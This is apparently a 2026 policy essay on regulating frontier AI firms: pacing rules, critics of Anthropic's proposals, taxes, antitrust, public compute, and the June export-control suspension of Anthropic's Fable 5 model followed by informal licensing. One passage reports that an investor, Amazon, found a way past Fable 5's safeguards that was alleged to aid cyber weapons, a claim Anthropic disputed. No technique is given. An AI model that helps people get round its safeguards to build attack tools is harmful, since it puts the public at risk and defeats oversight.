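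Pacing can shorten a leader's technical lead, but it might also raise profits. In the invented example Amodei gave Patel, a model earns $3 billion a year after running costs. If every frontier company had to wait, so that each model stayed current for another 75 days, that model would earn about $600 million more ($3 billion × 75/365) at no extra training cost. Challengers that did not have to wait could compete away much of that money. A pacing rule that covered every serious competitor would preserve the companies' ranking and let them keep the extra profit.

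None of these rules limits what a company may spend on lobbying, and most of them give it another agency to lobby. Amodei's inference therefore holds for control over dangerous capabilities, and for a technical lead if the rule exempts challengers, but not for the trillion-dollar fortunes and captured governments he described in his essays.

### Who sets the terms

Some critics want AI regulated, but not on terms set by the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he argues that all the proposals in Amodei's September essay benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. As evidence of Anthropic's priorities, he notes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public."

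Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf predicts that an evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would come from people invested in the company's success. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

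Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for mandatory tests and for government power to block models. In November he also asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which answers Karpf's point about government force. The problem of pay is harder to solve, because even if a government charged developers a fee and set the evaluators' salaries itself, the evaluators would still work beside people who earned far more.

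Noah does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution either, but he also rejects the White House's position and calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation. Merchant (2026) is harsher in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calling Anthropic's draft bill "a bad joke" and rejecting all the AI companies' plans for how their technology will serve the public.

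A company can propose a good rule, and officials can check its draft for loopholes, but they are less likely to notice what the draft leaves out. Anthropic's safety proposals cover biological weapons and evaluators in detail but contain little about prices, exclusive deals or who owns the chips. In 2024 the company asked California to delete the part of SB 1047 that dealt most directly with such matters. A legislature that worked only from Anthropic's drafts might pass a good safety law and do nothing about market power.

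### Taxes and a public stake

In remarks that Rupar (2026) posted on 13 September, Amodei said it was "very strange that this technology is being built by a private company" and that "the government and the public needs to have a stake." He said this was why Anthropic had supported regulation. But a stake usually means a share of ownership or profits, which regulation does not provide.

In June, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments might have to support a large part of the workforce. He suggested they could pay for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He also suggested universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists wage insurance and tax incentives among Anthropic's other economic proposals.

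These ideas are the best reply to Karpf's charge that everything Amodei proposes helps Anthropic, because a tax on AI companies would cost Anthropic and its owners money. But they are much vaguer than Amodei's safety proposals. He named no tax rate and told ABC News only that "we could imagine" such taxes.

In January Amodei had imagined an AI industry earning $3 trillion a year. A 10% tax on that income would raise $300 billion, or a little under $900 for each American. But a company that spends everything it earns on its next model has little profit to tax, and owners generally pay American capital gains tax only when they sell. A founder who never sold would keep the fortune and the shares' voting rights.

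Taxes can therefore shrink the fortunes that buy political influence, but only slowly. They do not change who decides what a model may do.

### Antitrust, public compute and public ownership

Antitrust law is the usual remedy for market power, and the frontier companies have asked for relief from it so they can agree to slow down together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure the safety talks instead. Their suspicion is reasonable, because antitrust law is normally meant to stop competitors from agreeing to delay new products. If the government set the pace, the companies would have less need to negotiate it among themselves.

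Karpf prefers using existing laws. He cites the view of Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Such cases could punish misconduct and deter exclusive deals. They would be less useful against size alone, because American antitrust law does not forbid a company from being large or ahead of its competitors. It would also be hard to call any developer a monopolist when five of them are within a factor of three of one another in compute.

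If a court split a frontier company into two equal halves, each would have half the compute to train a model. Under the 2020 scaling formula, that model's loss would be about 3.5% higher (2^0.05 ≈ 1.035). If compute grows fourfold each year, each half would need about six months to reach the compute the whole company had before the split. Two competing companies with separate managements would then decide what their models may do, and the technical setback would be fairly modest. The split would also add a company to the race that Amodei wants to slow, and foreign developers would gain about six months on both halves.

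Public compute would address the chip shortage directly. One 2025 proposal is California's CalCompute, the public cluster planned under SB 53. Under the earlier training-cost assumptions, a cluster that could complete one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year would need about 8,000 H100 chips and cost $139 million a year to rent. It could instead run about 250 copies of Hyperstack's setup for Kimi K3. That would greatly help universities and small companies, but 8,000 chips is less than 0.5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so the frontier companies would face little added competition.

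Public ownership could in principle limit every kind of power, because an owner can collect the profits and choose the management. In practice, governments may accept less control. When the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it did not ask for a board seat. A larger stake with voting rights would give the public more control, at least formally, but it would also give the government a reason to favour its own company. For example, a government that owned part of Anthropic could profit from blocking an OpenAI model.

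### The June 2026 export controls

That danger exists even without ownership. Baker objected to a world in which Anthropic and the US government decide who gets access to AI. Two months earlier, the Commerce Department had shown how much power the government already had.

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a small number of cybersecurity partners. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not verify its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

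*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the probable legal basis, which the government did not publish. The Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as physical goods, and they treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

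Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible but uncertain. A model's weights fit the regulations best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model online. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not go that far. The Harvard Law Review also calls the regulations a strained fit.

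Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration the company reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known.

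Anthropic's later tests support its account, though it ran them in its own defence. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order removed very little dangerous capability from the world. The department also had no way to withdraw Kimi.

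The government had also quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the Pentagon tried to label the company a "supply chain risk." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but there was no published standard that Anthropic could use to show that it was.

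The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The models were unavailable for 18 days, according to Economic Security Project.

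The order reduced Anthropic's control over its own products, but it may have increased the company's political influence. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. It also offered evaluations and tools that officials could apply to the whole industry, so its competitors may have to pass tests that Anthropic helped to write.

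### Licensing in practice

On 2 June, ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt.

The voluntary scheme was nevertheless hard to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. An analyst had predicted that the executive order would amount to involuntary licensing, and on 26 June he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. A company that agrees to a request also has no order to challenge in court,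 so this kind of licensing is harder to contest than ordinary licensing.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives the fullest account of the danger. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he imagines a president who secretly lets the Republican National Committee use the newest models before an election but refuses the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, and he accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. He objects that under secret rules, no outsider could tell if such abuses occurred.

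In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the framework was still unpublished. It was not known which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conservatives have similar worries. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a government that can block a company's revenue can also demand concessions, which might at first concern safety and later extend to what a model is allowed to say.

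### Amodei's safeguards against the government

Several proposals in Amodei's June essay would limit what the state may do with AI. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and make those used elsewhere subject to oversight by courts and senior human commanders, perhaps with an off switch that judges control. He would stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk and analysing it with AI. He would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. This access would protect citizens against the state but also make them more dependent on the companies that sell the best models.

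Amodei suggests more separation of power within companies than is usual in private business. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic designed the trust, which makes it a weaker check than one imposed by law.

Amodei also wanted safeguards on the power to block models. The June order came two days after he published them and lacked most of them.

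| What Amodei or Anthropic had asked for | What happened in June |
|---|---|
| Action only on four specified risks | The concern was cyberattacks, one of the four, but the letter gave no details |
| Assessment by a qualified third party | The evidence came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers |
| Protection against political favouritism | The government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models |
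| A transparent process set out in statute | The department used export rules and did not publish its legal basis |

Safeguards against a vindictive government also protect a careless company. The October draft bill is an extreme example because it requires proof of an imminent disaster. In June the department acted within three days of Fable 5's release. That was apparently too hasty in this case, though some emergencies would require a much faster response.

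In its June framework, Anthropic suggested temporary restrictions that would lapse without a court's approval. These would reduce the conflict. Under them, the Commerce Department could have acted just as quickly on 12 June, but it would have had to show a judge its evidence.
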